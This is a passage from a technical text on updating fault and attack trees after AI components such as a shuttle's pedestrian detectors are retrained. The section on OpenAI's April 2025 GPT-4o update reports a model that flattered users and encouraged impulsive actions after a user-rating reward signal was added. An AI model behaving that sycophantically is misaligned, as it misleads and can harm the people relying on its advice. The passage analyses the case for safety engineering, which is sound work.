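A *change record* lists, for each release, what changed in the data, model, inputs, outputs, connections and permissions. These are some of the entries for the shuttle, with the parts of its trees that each one leads to:

| Field | Entry | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Release 2: both detectors train on the same recordings | The AND gate above the two detectors |
| Model | Release 2: both detectors have new weights | Every leaf that belongs to either detector |
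| Inputs | Release 3: the braking software reads a map of posters | Whether the fault tree has a leaf for a wrong map |
| Outputs | Release 3: the braking software can discard a detection | Every path from the detectors to the brakes |
| Connections | Release 3: fleet recordings go into future training sets | The attack branch for training data |
| Permissions | Release 3: anyone who edits the map can stop the shuttle braking at that spot | Attacks by insiders or through stolen accounts |

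The entry about fleet recordings would be easy to leave out because nothing in the vehicle changes. A field with no changes should still have an entry marked "no change", to show that somebody checked.

Manufacturers of medical devices with AI functions can write a related document, a predetermined change control plan, before they make any changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives guidance on these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A Federal Register notice (2024) about an earlier version of the guidance explains that a plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each modification in it. A team with such a plan can compare it with the change record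 to find changes that the plan doesn't cover, whose impact nobody has assessed in advance.

The record also needs the version of the test software. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested a video model on 506 pairs of videos, asking it to pick the physically possible video in each pair. They then changed only how the test software scored the videos. Accuracy rose from 48.5 to 51.1 per cent even though the number of correct verdicts fell from 228 to 226, because more pairs ended in a tie and the accuracy figure excluded ties. The outcome changed for 214 pairs. A team that updates a detector and its test software together could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other, so it should rerun the old detector on the new software.

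In conventional software, tools can follow dependencies in the code to select the tests that a change might affect. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that there is no guarantee of finding every affected test this way when a model's weights change, so developers have to measure how many failures a selection method misses. An analyst can therefore use a trace to decide which leaves of a tree to check first, but not to justify skipping any leaf of a retrained component.

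An outside company that supplies the model may replace it without notice. The team then has no record of the change to trace, and its best protection is to run a fixed set of test cases at regular intervals.

### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured these flips in image classifiers with a simple rate:

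negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) ÷ (all test cases)

Researchers compared two copies of a classifier whose training differed only in the random starting values. Both copies classified 78.3 per cent of the images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of all the images. If each copy were right on half of the images they disagreed on, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2 per cent with no change in accuracy.

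Updating a language model can also make it fail on questions it used to answer correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 3,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro test, Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5, but it got 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong, or 29.3 per cent. (The formula of Yan and colleagues divides by all 3,000 questions instead, which gives about 12 per cent.) Across five updates and six benchmarks, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6 to 55.2 per cent.

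Retesting only the cases on which the old model was unsure would save work, but it could miss flips. Sheng and Lu found that low confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, but little better than chance on one of their two programming tests. That test had only 10 to 17 flips per update, so its result is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the shortcut. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that even high-confidence cases can flip, and that flips are most likely when an update adds new classes. The shuttle's team should therefore expect flips if a new detector reports cyclists as a separate class.

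The number of flips also depends on what counts as a failure. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a question-answering system's retriever, the component that looks up passages for a language model to use. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions than the old retriever did. On a set of questions that need several pieces of evidence, with ten passages retrieved per question, the replacements failed on about 2 per cent of the old retriever's successes when success meant finding one relevant passage, and on 12 to 17 per cent when it meant finding all of them. An analyst should therefore count flips using the definition of failure in the leaf's record, which may be stricter than the benchmark's.

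A leaf's value depends on the total number of errors, so a negative flip doesn't by itself make it wrong. But a model that makes the same number of errors on different cases may now fail together with another component, so the AND gate above them needs a new test. The flips may also be concentrated in one group of people.

### When the total falls and one group gets worse

Release 2 halved the camera detector's miss rate. These are the expected results per 100,000 encounters, with an invented release 1 figure for wheelchair users:

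| Person ahead | Encounters | Missed by release 1 | Missed by release 2 | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a wheelchair | 400 | 8 | 98 | 92 | 2 |
| Anyone else | 99,600 | 992 | 402 | 110 | 700 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 202 | 702 |

The negative flip rate is only 0.2 per cent, but nearly half of the flips involve people in wheelchairs, who make up 0.4 per cent of encounters. The detector used to miss 2 per cent of them and now misses more than 24 per cent. Sorting the newly missed people by type would reveal this, even if nobody had thought of wheelchairs when drawing the tree.

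*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to find such changes with less labelling. If the old and new models give the same output for an input, the update makes no difference there, whatever the right answer is, so people need to label only the cases where the models disagree. In Balachandran's experiments, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when cases were labelled regardless of disagreement. For the shuttle, someone would have to look at 904 of the 100,000 encounters, plus any recordings in which only one of the releases reported a person who wasn't there.

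This method measures the difference between two models, not the error rate of either. The 298 people whom both releases miss would never come up for inspection, so the leaf's value still has to come from a fully labelled sample. Balachandran's guarantees also don't cover outputs that need a judge's opinion, such as a chatbot's advice.

Failure to detect a decline is a poor reason to keep a leaf's old value, especially if the group is small. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update with 32 groups and 512 test cases in each. One group had become worse by slightly more than the permitted amount. The update passed in 99.7 per cent of trials under a rule that accepted it unless significant harm was detected, but in only 2.6 per cent under a rule that required evidence that every group was within the limit.

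Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examined audits that check whether an update has changed the gap in error rates between demographic groups. They call for separate results for each group and an explicit decision margin. Separate results matter because the gap can also narrow when the error rate rises for the better-served group.

Attack trees need the same comparison, with attacks as the test cases. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes *robustness negative flips*, where the new model still handles the normal input correctly, but an attacker can now fool it with an altered version that would not have fooled the old model. In a small pilot of *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, retraining sometimes raised accuracy while making the classifier less robust to superficial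 changes in the text. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, caused the most regressions. A team should therefore keep the altered objects that did not fool release 1 and try them again on release 2.

### Testing for lost independence

To find out whether the two detectors fail together, the team has to run both on the same encounters and sort the results into four groups: both found the person, only the camera did, only the lidar did, or neither did.

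Suppose the team does this for release 2 with 5,000 encounters and gets the expected 25 camera misses and 50 lidar misses. If the misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 25 × 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.25, but at the true joint rate of 0.001 it is 5.

For rare events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k cases when the expected number is m:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

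With m = 0.25, the probabilities under independence are:

- No joint misses: 77.9 per cent
- One: 19.5 per cent
- Two: 2.4 per cent
- Three or more: 0.2 per cent

If the team decides in advance to reject independence at three or more joint misses, it will raise a false alarm about once in 500 tests. At the true rate, it will find that many about 88 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the joint misses in release 2 involve wheelchairs, so the team could then probably identify the common cause from the recordings of a handful of cases.

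Fewer than three joint misses would not prove that the sensors' misses are independent. If the lidar missed 4 per cent of the people whom the camera missed, which was enough to cancel the benefit of retraining, the expected number of joint misses would be 1, and the chance of seeing three or more would be only 8 per cent. With 50,000 encounters, the expected number would be 2.5 if the misses were independent and 10 with this overlap, so the two cases would be much easier to tell apart.

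The calculation also assumes that the encounters are separate. Thirty frames of one person in a wheelchair count as one encounter, and counting each frame could make a single miss look like proof of a common cause. The encounters should reflect normal traffic, because extra recordings of wheelchairs would inflate the joint miss rate.

This kind of test can support an assumption of independence under limited conditions. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analysed a driverless freight train with two detection channels, each with its own cameras, processor board and power supply. Bad weather could affect both, but the researchers expected at least one channel to recognise it and raise a fault. They therefore tested for independence only in the absence of such weather, and concluded that the channels missed obstacles independently. After updating either channel,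 a team would have to repeat the test and check that the channels still recognised bad weather.

An update is less likely to change which conditions are difficult. Cao and colleagues repeated their comparison of camera and lidar detectors with three camera detectors of very different quality. The numbers changed each time, but with all three, pedestrians were detected only by the camera more often than cars were. This suggests that an analyst can keep a branch for a known difficult condition as a starting point if the team measures its values again.

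### Comparing inputs, outputs and permissions

To catch a change like the poster map in release 3, the team has to compare what each component receives, sends, and is allowed to do.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that an interface description define more than file formats. It should also define the object types, the units and coordinate systems, the period each output covers, and how the component expresses uncertainty and handles unknown objects. They also recommend that developers keep versions of these descriptions alongside the model and training data. A team could then compare two versions line by line. If the newer version added an object type called "cyclist", for instance, the team would know to check whether the braking software reacts to it.

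When checking permissions, comparing what a component can actually do is safer than comparing what its documentation lists. If an assistant gains an e-mail tool, the analyst should check who can write to it, whom it can write to, and which data it can attach. An addition to any of these may create a new attack, even if the model's weights and test results have not changed. Removing a permission can also matter, because a countermeasure may have depended on it.

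### What drift monitors miss

After release, many teams run a *drift monitor*, software that compares recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones and raises an alarm if their statistics differ. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that such monitors don't need labels (the correct answers) but may react to shifts that don't affect performance. Monitors that track errors directly avoid this problem but usually need labels.

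In some systems, a monitor can estimate errors without labels. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, did this for models that estimate how a radio signal changes on its way to a base station. They withheld some of the known reference signals from the model, checked how well it reconstructed them, and raised an alarm when the estimated error stayed high. In simulations, the alarm met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 cases, and in 128 when they set its threshold to allow for occasional extreme values.

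The shuttle could use a similar check. When it sees a person clearly at 5 metres, it can determine whether the camera had reported that person at 25 metres. This would estimate the miss rate without human labels, although it would leave out anyone the shuttle never detected.

Even an accurate estimate of a component's error may be a poor guide to how likely the top event is. In one simulation by Darabi and colleagues, the system kept switching to whichever model had the lowest estimated error, and 33 to 39 per cent of data blocks failed, compared with 16 to 17 per cent under a conventional method. Because the system can get worse even when a leaf improves, the team should also track near misses and other events close to the top of the tree.

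*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes monitoring disagreement between models, instead of shifts in the data, as another way to reduce false alarms. But all these monitors cover only the parts of the system that somebody has already chosen to measure. When the shuttle gets its poster map, the streets look the same and the detectors report the same people, so a monitor on the detectors has no change to report. It would also miss an attacker who stages a few ordinary-looking scenes for the next round of training. Drift monitors are useful for deciding when to measure a leaf again, but they can't confirm that the tree's structure is still right.

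### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

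The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, such signals make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

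Before release, the offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, also gave generally positive results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' warning, and later said this was "the wrong call". The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

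OpenAI's account does not mention a fault tree, but one could have included this branch:

- **User acts on a harmful idea that the assistant encouraged** (AND)
  - User brings a harmful idea to the assistant
  - Assistant agrees with the idea or encourages it
  - User follows the encouragement

The update affected the second leaf. If the leaf's record had listed the reward signals among the known training causes, reviewers could have traced the new signal in the change record to that leaf. They would then have found no test evidence recorded there, which is a more concrete objection to a release than a feeling that something is off. This is hindsight, and the tree would have helped only if someone had drawn that branch. But OpenAI already knew about the risk, so someone could plausibly have drawn it.

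The case involves all four kinds of change. The probability of the second leaf rose. The training and one of the release tests, the user trial, were also dependent, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well in the trial, so an analyst could not treat the trial as an independent check. In an attack tree, the ratings would be a new route into the training data, although OpenAI reports no attack through them. The top event had also become more important, because people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, put the number of weekly users at 500 million.

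The harm here seems to have come from the combination of changes, so tracing each one separately would not have been enough. The team has to test the finished release as well as its parts. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that no launch is "small".

### From the finding to the action

Finally, the analyst decides what to do with the tree. If an update fits several rows of the table below, the analyst should start with the lowest of them, because redrawing a branch may change which leaves need values, and a new top event may change the whole tree. If nobody can find out what changed, for instance because a supplier won't say, it is safest to treat the component as new and redraw its branch.

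| Finding | Kind of change | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interfaces, data sources and permissions are the same, and tests show that error rates and joint failures are within limits set in advance | None that matters to the tree | Keep the tree and record the new version | A faster lidar detector gives the same answers as the old one |
| An error rate or an attack's success rate has changed, overall or in one group | Value of a leaf | Re-estimate the leaf, and split it if one group differs | The camera detector misses more people in fog |
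| Components fail together more often than the product rule predicts | Dependence | Add a common cause and measure its probability | Both detectors miss people in wheelchairs |
| A component has a new input, output, data source, tool or permission, or an output has a new meaning | Structure | Redraw the branch and recompute the minimal cut sets | The braking software starts to use a poster map |
| The system has a new use, or a different accident or attacker's goal now matters | Meaning of the top event | Restart the analysis from the top event | The shuttle moves to faster streets |

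## Revising the structure of the tree

When the shuttle's developers added the poster map, somebody had to add an event for it to the fault tree and choose the gate above it. Engineers in industry have mostly done such work by hand. *Towards the Adoption of Model-based Engineering for the Development of Safety-critical Systems* (Zeller, Ratiu and Höfig, 2021) describes projects at Siemens in which safety engineers had to review every fault tree completely after each design change. Many of the system architectures existed only as boxes and lines in a drawing program, which left little that software could compare between versions.

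Researchers have tried three ways to reduce this work:

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint revision: change the tree whenever the system model changes | A current architecture model with links to the tree, and a person to choose gates | Changes inside a component, such as retraining |
| Regeneration: let software build a new tree from the system model | A description of how each component fails | Any change after which nobody revises the description |
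| Inference: let software work out the tree from operating data | Records of component failures and of the top event | Failures that have not happened yet, or that nobody recorded |

The studies behind these methods used conventional systems, such as a factory unit, a steering system and domestic heaters, so it is an inference that the methods also apply to learned components.

### Joint revision

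In *Supporting Semi-Automatic Co-Evolution of Architecture and Fault Tree Models*, Getir, Grunske and colleagues (2018) studied a factory unit that picks up, stamps and sorts work pieces. They took 12 scenarios from its development, such as adding the stamp or a conveyor belt. For each scenario they drew an architecture model and the matching fault trees by hand, with links between the components and their failures.

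Removing a subcomponent changed the fault trees more predictably than adding one. The 12 scenarios removed 11 subcomponents, and the basic event linked to each one disappeared too. Only 71 per cent of the 49 added subcomponents were linked to a new basic event. One scenario, for example, added a sensor to recognise black plastic pieces, and neither fault tree changed.

Choosing the gates took more judgement. In one scenario, the engineers replaced the crane's five position sensors with more robust ones, which changed the basic events but not the gates. In a variant, they also kept the old sensors as backups, and the trees needed five new AND gates. Software that detects five new sensors can't determine from that alone whether they are backups, which belong under an AND gate, or perform a new function whose failure is enough to cause an accident.

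Getir and colleagues therefore concluded that nobody can fully automate the revision, and they wrote rules that recommend changes for a developer to accept or reject. Sixteen of these rules connect the architecture model with the fault trees. One of them, for example, creates a basic event for any component that has a recorded error but no event yet. The developer still has to decide which fault tree the event belongs in. When the crane got a sensor for the stamp's position, the full revision took five steps:

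1. Add the sensor to the architecture model.
2. Connect it to the other components.
3. Record a possible sensor error and link it to the sensor.
4. Create a basic event for that error.
5. Connect the basic event to an existing OR gate.

With the rules, moving from one scenario to the next took 55 steps on average, compared with 117 using the operations of a typical visual editor, an average saving of 52 per cent. Getir and colleagues calculated these figures from the differences between the models and did not time anyone at work, so the saving in effort could be smaller, especially if developers spend long choosing between recommendations. The rules could express every change in the case study, but the researchers had designed them for that same case. They also drew both kinds of model themselves, which different teams usually do in industry, and still found it "extremely hard" to keep the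 models consistent.

The rules respond only to changes in components and their connections, which seriously limits their use for learned components. If the shuttle's developers retrain a detector without changing its inputs and outputs, the architecture model stays the same and no rule applies. The rules would have produced no recommendations for Release 2, even though it made the shuttle nearly five times as likely to fail.

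A team could get around this by entering each retrained model as a new component that replaces the old one. The old basic event would then have to be removed, as it was with the crane's sensors, and someone would have to place a new one and check the gate above it. Including the training recordings in the architecture model, as the redrawn shuttle tree does, would also help, because connecting both detectors to the same recordings would then be a visible change. Neither idea has been tested, but both need only the kinds of links that the factory study used.

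### Regenerating a fault tree

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) avoids editing the tree at all. Papadopoulos, Grante and colleagues (2005), in *Continuous Assessment of Designs and Re-use in Model-Based Safety Analysis*, explain how it works:

1. Engineers draw a model of the components and the connections between them.
2. For each component, they write down how each possible output failure can arise, either from a fault inside the component or from a failure at its inputs. An output can be missing (an *omission*), present when it should not be (a *commission*), wrong in value, too early or too late.
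3. Software follows the connections through the model and combines these descriptions into fault trees for the whole system.
4. After a design change, the engineers correct the affected descriptions and run the software again.

Suppose a component needs only one of its two inputs to produce its output. Its description would be:

output missing = component fails to respond OR (input 1 missing AND input 2 missing)

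The software replaces "input 1 missing" with the causes listed for the component that supplies input 1, then repeats this step until only basic events remain. If both inputs depend on the same component, its fault appears as one shared event, so the tree doesn't treat the inputs as independent.

A design change can move a cause from one tree to another. In one of the paper's examples, a component sometimes produces an unwanted output, and the designers add a monitor that blocks its output whenever this happens. The unwanted output disappears from the analysis, but its causes now lead to a missing output. If the shuttle's developers added a similar monitor against false detections, needless braking would become less likely, but the tree for failing to brake would need a new branch. An engineer who edits one tree by hand could easily forget to update the other, whereas HiP-HOPS regenerates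 both.

How much work this saves depends on how many descriptions the engineers can reuse. Papadopoulos and colleagues allow direct reuse within a system if a component receives the same inputs and performs the same operation. Retraining a detector changes the operation it performs, so on a strict reading the engineers should check its description after every model update. This makes the reuse condition more useful for learned components than the factory study's rules, but people have to apply it, because regenerating the shuttle's tree from unrevised descriptions will produce the same tree.

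The method can also represent failures caused by shared training data, because engineers can attach a failure to a whole subsystem as well as to single components. The paper's example is electromagnetic interference that stops all of a subsystem's outputs. The shuttle's engineers could group the two detectors into one subsystem and attach "neither detector recognises a person in a wheelchair" to it. The generated tree would then contain the weakness once, above the AND gate for separate misses, but someone would still have to discover it through testing.

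Volvo tried HiP-HOPS on a prototype steering system with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the tyres. The models had hundreds of components and produced tens of thousands of cut sets, far too many to maintain by hand. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the initial descriptions "far from trivial" to write, but report that reusing them substantially reduced the effort. They give no figures for the reduction, and the trial was still running when they published. The trial is good evidence that the method can handle a large conventional design, but weaker evidence of how much time it saves.

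### Regenerating an attack tree

Attack trees are harder to generate because the system model describes what the system should do, and attackers act outside that description. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 papers. Some methods translate a system model directly, some first check it for violations of security rules, and some match it against known weaknesses. All of them need information about the system, so an outdated description leads to an outdated tree. Konsta and colleagues also found that few of the tools were openly available and that others could rarely reproduce the results.

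Paul (2014), in *Towards Automating the Construction & Maintenance of Attack Trees*, proposes a method that pays unusual attention to maintenance. Paul works for the defence and technology company Thales and drew on experience with the European satellite navigation system Galileo, where some attack trees filled 40 pages. The published example is a taxi whose brakes an attacker wants to interfere with. The tree grows by one layer in each of six steps:

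1. **Goal.** The analyst states the feared event in a fixed form, here the loss of integrity of manual braking on the car. Software can then find the parts of the architecture that it refers to.
2. **States.** The software adds a branch for every state in which the function can run. The taxi has only one, operating with the engine running.
3. **Types of target.** Each state splits into hardware, software, networks and people. The analyst can skip this step.
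4. **Entry points.** Under each type, the software lists the parts involved in braking that an attacker could reach, such as the pedal, the braking control and the driver.
5. **Threats.** A security database supplies the threats to each entry point. An attacker could put pressure on the driver, for example, or overload the driver with tasks.
6. **Attackers.** The software adds the people who might carry out each threat, with an AND gate for any preconditions. It leaves out only people whom the model shows to be harmless and without access.

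Every node in the upper layers links to the architecture model. If the designers rename a state, its label in the tree changes automatically. If they delete a state, the software attaches a warning to the subtree below it, and a security expert decides what to do.

It is sensible not to delete the subtree automatically, because other parts of the tree can depend on the same state. In one of Paul's examples, an attacker plants malicious code in the braking control while the car is in maintenance and activates it once the car is moving. Deleting the maintenance state would affect an attack listed under the operating state, where the warning may not appear. The expert should search the whole tree for preconditions that mention the deleted state.

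Like the factory study's rules, the warnings miss a retrained model that keeps the same interfaces, because it changes no state, entry point or link. Paul's method also covers only attacks on the working system, so Paul suggests adding a branch by hand for attacks during development, such as the theft of design documents. That branch may well be the most important one for a learned system, since it would have to contain the bribed labeller, the corrupted pretrained model and the staged street scenes that made release 3 so cheap to attack.

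Paul intended the method for large new systems, not for changes to existing ones. The main reason is that designers of a new system start without an existing design, so the method can build the core attack trees quickly and then help trace the effects of design changes. Contracts for design and risk assessment also usually end when the customer takes delivery. An operator that keeps its architecture model current could presumably continue to use the method, although nobody has reported doing so. The study tested whether the approach was feasible and did not measure how much time it saved. Paul considers the sixth step, choosing the attackers, the least convincing.

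### Inferring the tree from data

If a system keeps good records of its failures, software can look for a tree that fits them. Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga (2019), in *Fault Trees from Data*, use an evolutionary search, which improves a collection of candidate trees by random changes and selection. Each record lists which basic events happened and whether the top event did. The search then runs as follows:

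1. Start with two simple trees. One joins all the basic events with an AND gate, and the other joins them with an OR gate.
2. Make new trees by random changes, such as adding or deleting a gate, turning an AND into an OR, moving a basic event, or swapping branches between two trees.
3. Calculate each tree's fitness.
4. Keep the fittest trees and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a tree fits every record, the trees stop improving, or the search reaches a set limit.

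Fitness is the share of records for which a tree gives the correct result:

fitness = (records where the tree predicts the top event correctly) ÷ (all records)

On 9,000 industrial records of nozzle failures, with eight basic events, the best tree reached a fitness of 0.997, and experts confirmed that it made sense. The search can also keep a known part of the tree fixed and build only the rest. In tests on artificial data, fixing the top two layers kept accuracy above 95 per cent and made the search up to ten times faster. This option suits an updated system because an analyst can keep the branches that the update did not change. Errors in the data reduced accuracy, though by less than with most of the other methods tested.

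Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*, found that a search for accuracy alone could produce enormous trees that differed greatly from one run to the next. Their program, FT-MOEA, can also minimise the size of the tree and the difference between its minimal cut sets and those in the data, along with the share of wrong predictions. For a spacecraft propulsion system, it took about 20 minutes to find a tree with the correct cut sets and 14 elements, compared with 23 in the published original. The search for accuracy alone ran for about four hours without finding an exact match. Across the six systems tested, a low share of wrong predictions did not guarantee correct cut sets.

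Those results came from artificial data that had no errors and included every possible combination of basic events. In the propulsion example, the researchers generated 250,000 records. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues call complete failure data for complex systems "virtually impossible" to obtain. Without the finer splits, the shuttle's tree for release 3 has only four basic events, and so 16 combinations. But the combination in which both detectors miss, the map is wrong and the brakes fail would occur about once in 330 billion encounters, even after accounting for the detectors' shared weakness.

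### Rare failures and trees that fit equally well

Rare failures also make accuracy a misleading score. The starting tree that joins all four of the shuttle's basic events with an AND gate predicts a failure to brake only if all four happen together, even though faulty brakes are enough by themselves. Its fitness would still be 0.9987, because the shuttle brakes as it should in all but 0.13 per cent of encounters. That is higher than the 0.997 of the experts' nozzle tree. A fitness score therefore means little unless we also know how often the top event happened in the data. For the shuttle, it would be better to score the trees separately on the encounters in which it failed to brake.

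Collecting more data helps, but the amounts needed are large. Linard and colleagues generated 10 million records for each of seven published fault trees to cope with low failure rates. A shuttle fleet with 1,000 encounters a day would take 27 years to collect that many, and its developers would probably replace the detectors many times before then.

Several trees may fit the same records equally well. This is harmless when the trees are logically equivalent, but sometimes they disagree about a combination of events that the records do not contain. For example, if the brakes fail with probability 0.00001 per encounter, 10,000 recorded encounters will probably include no brake failures. A tree in which a brake fault alone causes an accident then fits no better than one in which an accident requires both a brake fault and a detector miss. An engineer who knows how brakes work can rule out the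 second tree, but the program cannot unless someone specifies that part of the structure in advance.

Real data bring further difficulties. In *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data*, Verkuil, Budde and Bucur (2022) used 31 million daily readings from domestic heaters in the Netherlands. Their program found a threshold for each sensor to turn its readings into yes-or-no events, then searched for gates. It produced 44 trees, which they scored by the correlation between the inputs and output of the top gate, with a maximum of 1. The best trees reached 0.96, but these were for water-temperature warnings, at least some of which the heaters trigger from the same temperature sensors. For almost every other failure, the score was around 0.3. Technicians confirmed that the trees for failures they understood well included relevant sensors, so such a tree can suggest what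 to investigate, but a correlation of 0.3 is too weak to justify a gate in a safety analysis.

### Data from the previous model

Linard and colleagues argue that inference adapts to changes in a system, while regeneration requires engineers to remodel it first. Their argument holds only if sensors monitor every component throughout, including the replacements. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds when a model is updated.

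Records from before retraining describe the old model. For example, "Camera missed the person" in a log from release 1 is evidence about the release 1 detector. A team can recover some of this evidence by running the new detectors on the old sensor recordings and replacing the old misses with the new ones. This works for the detectors because their input doesn't depend on what the shuttle did next. For the braking software, the team would need a simulation, because if the shuttle brakes at a different moment, its sensors record a different scene afterwards.

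The other reason is that the records may have no field for a new component. Suppose the team combines a million records from release 2 with 10,000 from release 3, and in three of the new ones a wrong map suppressed the detection of a real person. Without a field for the map, these three look like errors in the data, because the detectors and brakes worked and the shuttle still didn't brake. A tree with no map event would be wrong about only those three of more than a million records, so the search could barely improve the tree's accuracy by changing it. The team should therefore keep each release's records separate and update the list of fields from the change record before it collects any data.

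Data on missed people are also scarce, because a shuttle doesn't log people it fails to detect. To fill in the missing entries, someone has to review the recordings or use another sensor.

### Repairing a tree after an anomaly

Software can look for events that the existing tree does not cover, instead of inferring a whole tree. In *Safety + AI*, Gheraibia, Kabir and colleagues (2019) train a program on sensor readings from normal operation so that it can detect unusual ones. When it finds an anomaly, it identifies the readings responsible and checks whether the fault tree accounts for them. If the tree does not, the program recommends adding an event or correcting a gate. A person decides whether to follow the recommendation.

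The researchers illustrated this with an aircraft fuel system and four scenarios:

- Fuel stopped reaching an engine because of a fault at a pump. The tree already covered this, so it needed no repair.
- The fuel in one tank cooled to −45 °C and flowed more slowly. The program prepared a warning about reduced performance.
- The fuel cooled to −65 °C and stopped flowing. The tree had no event for fuel temperature, so the program recommended adding one.
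- A tank ran low because another tank had stopped refilling it. The tree contained all the relevant events, but joined them with an AND gate where it needed an OR gate.

The last two cases show that the approach can in principle find both a missing event and a wrong gate. But all the readings were invented, so they are no evidence of how often the program would be right in a real aircraft. The program also relies on correlations, which may connect a failure to something that merely happened at the same time.

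Gheraibia and colleagues' program rebuilds its reference for normal operation after every ten normal records. If it monitored a detector that learns in operation and gets slightly worse each day, each day's readings might be close enough to the previous ones to count as normal, and the decline would gradually become part of the reference. After a large update, harmless new behaviour could set off a series of alarms. A team could reduce both risks by keeping a fixed reference for each release and approving a new one only after testing.

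### Language models that draft trees, and language models that use them

A language model can draft a tree or use a finished one to find out what has gone wrong. These are separate skills, and a good result in one is not evidence that the model can do the other.

The evidence on drafting is mixed and mostly indirect. Leo and colleagues had a panel of language models score the attack trees and other output of ThreatForest, with a further check that could lower a score but never raise it. All the tool's capabilities scored below 0.75, which the researchers treat as a rough mark for "good". Ratings by a model from a different family were within one level of the panel's in 97.6 per cent of cases. But the researchers acknowledge that a model rating another model's work may miss the same problems, and they warn that the tool can invent attack steps that don't apply to the system.

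*SynAT* (2026) describes a tool that builds attack trees from online discussions. Human analysts reviewed 121 trees offered for a security knowledge base at Huawei and rejected 19. Thirteen of those described attacks that the knowledge base already contained, and six were hard to understand. This is encouraging, but the analysts were collecting attacks in general, not checking whether a tree was complete for a particular product.

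*SoK* (2025) studies a case closer to the shuttle. The researchers used a language model to turn each research paper about attacks on autonomous vehicle sensors into a graph, tracing the attack through the sensor error to its effect on the vehicle. Every graph contained a complete chain, and experts mostly found the chains realistic. The model was much less dependable at catching human mistakes, so the researchers recommend using its graphs as first drafts for people to check.

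For diagnosis, there is a proper benchmark. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *JFTA-Bench*, give a language model a fault tree and have it question a simulated user until it has found every underlying fault. The user answers vaguely and at some point corrects an earlier statement. The 126 trees have 140 nodes on average, and a session takes about 41 turns. These are the results on a sample of 372 cases:

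| Model | All faults found | With one or two faults | With five or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 65.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 56.6% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.4% | 55.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 34.4% | 24.6% |

All five models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. For most of them, the most common errors were in planning. A model might produce another question about a part of the tree that the user had already dealt with, even when its written reasoning correctly reflected the user's answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 found more faults when it received the tree as nested text than when it received a list of nodes and links, and the list took up more than twice as much space. A team that wants to use language models should therefore store its trees as structured text, not only as pictures.

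Language models also drafted most of the trees in the benchmark. Experts wrote three as examples, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the rest, and experts then reviewed them all. The scores in the table measure how well models use these corrected trees, not how good the drafts were.

Revising an existing tree after an update is a third task, and none of these results measures it. Until someone measures it, it seems reasonable to give a language model the change record and the old tree and ask for events that might be missing. An analyst can reject a bad suggestion fairly quickly. Letting the model return a complete new tree is riskier, because the analyst may not notice that it dropped a branch.

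### The poster map, handled three ways

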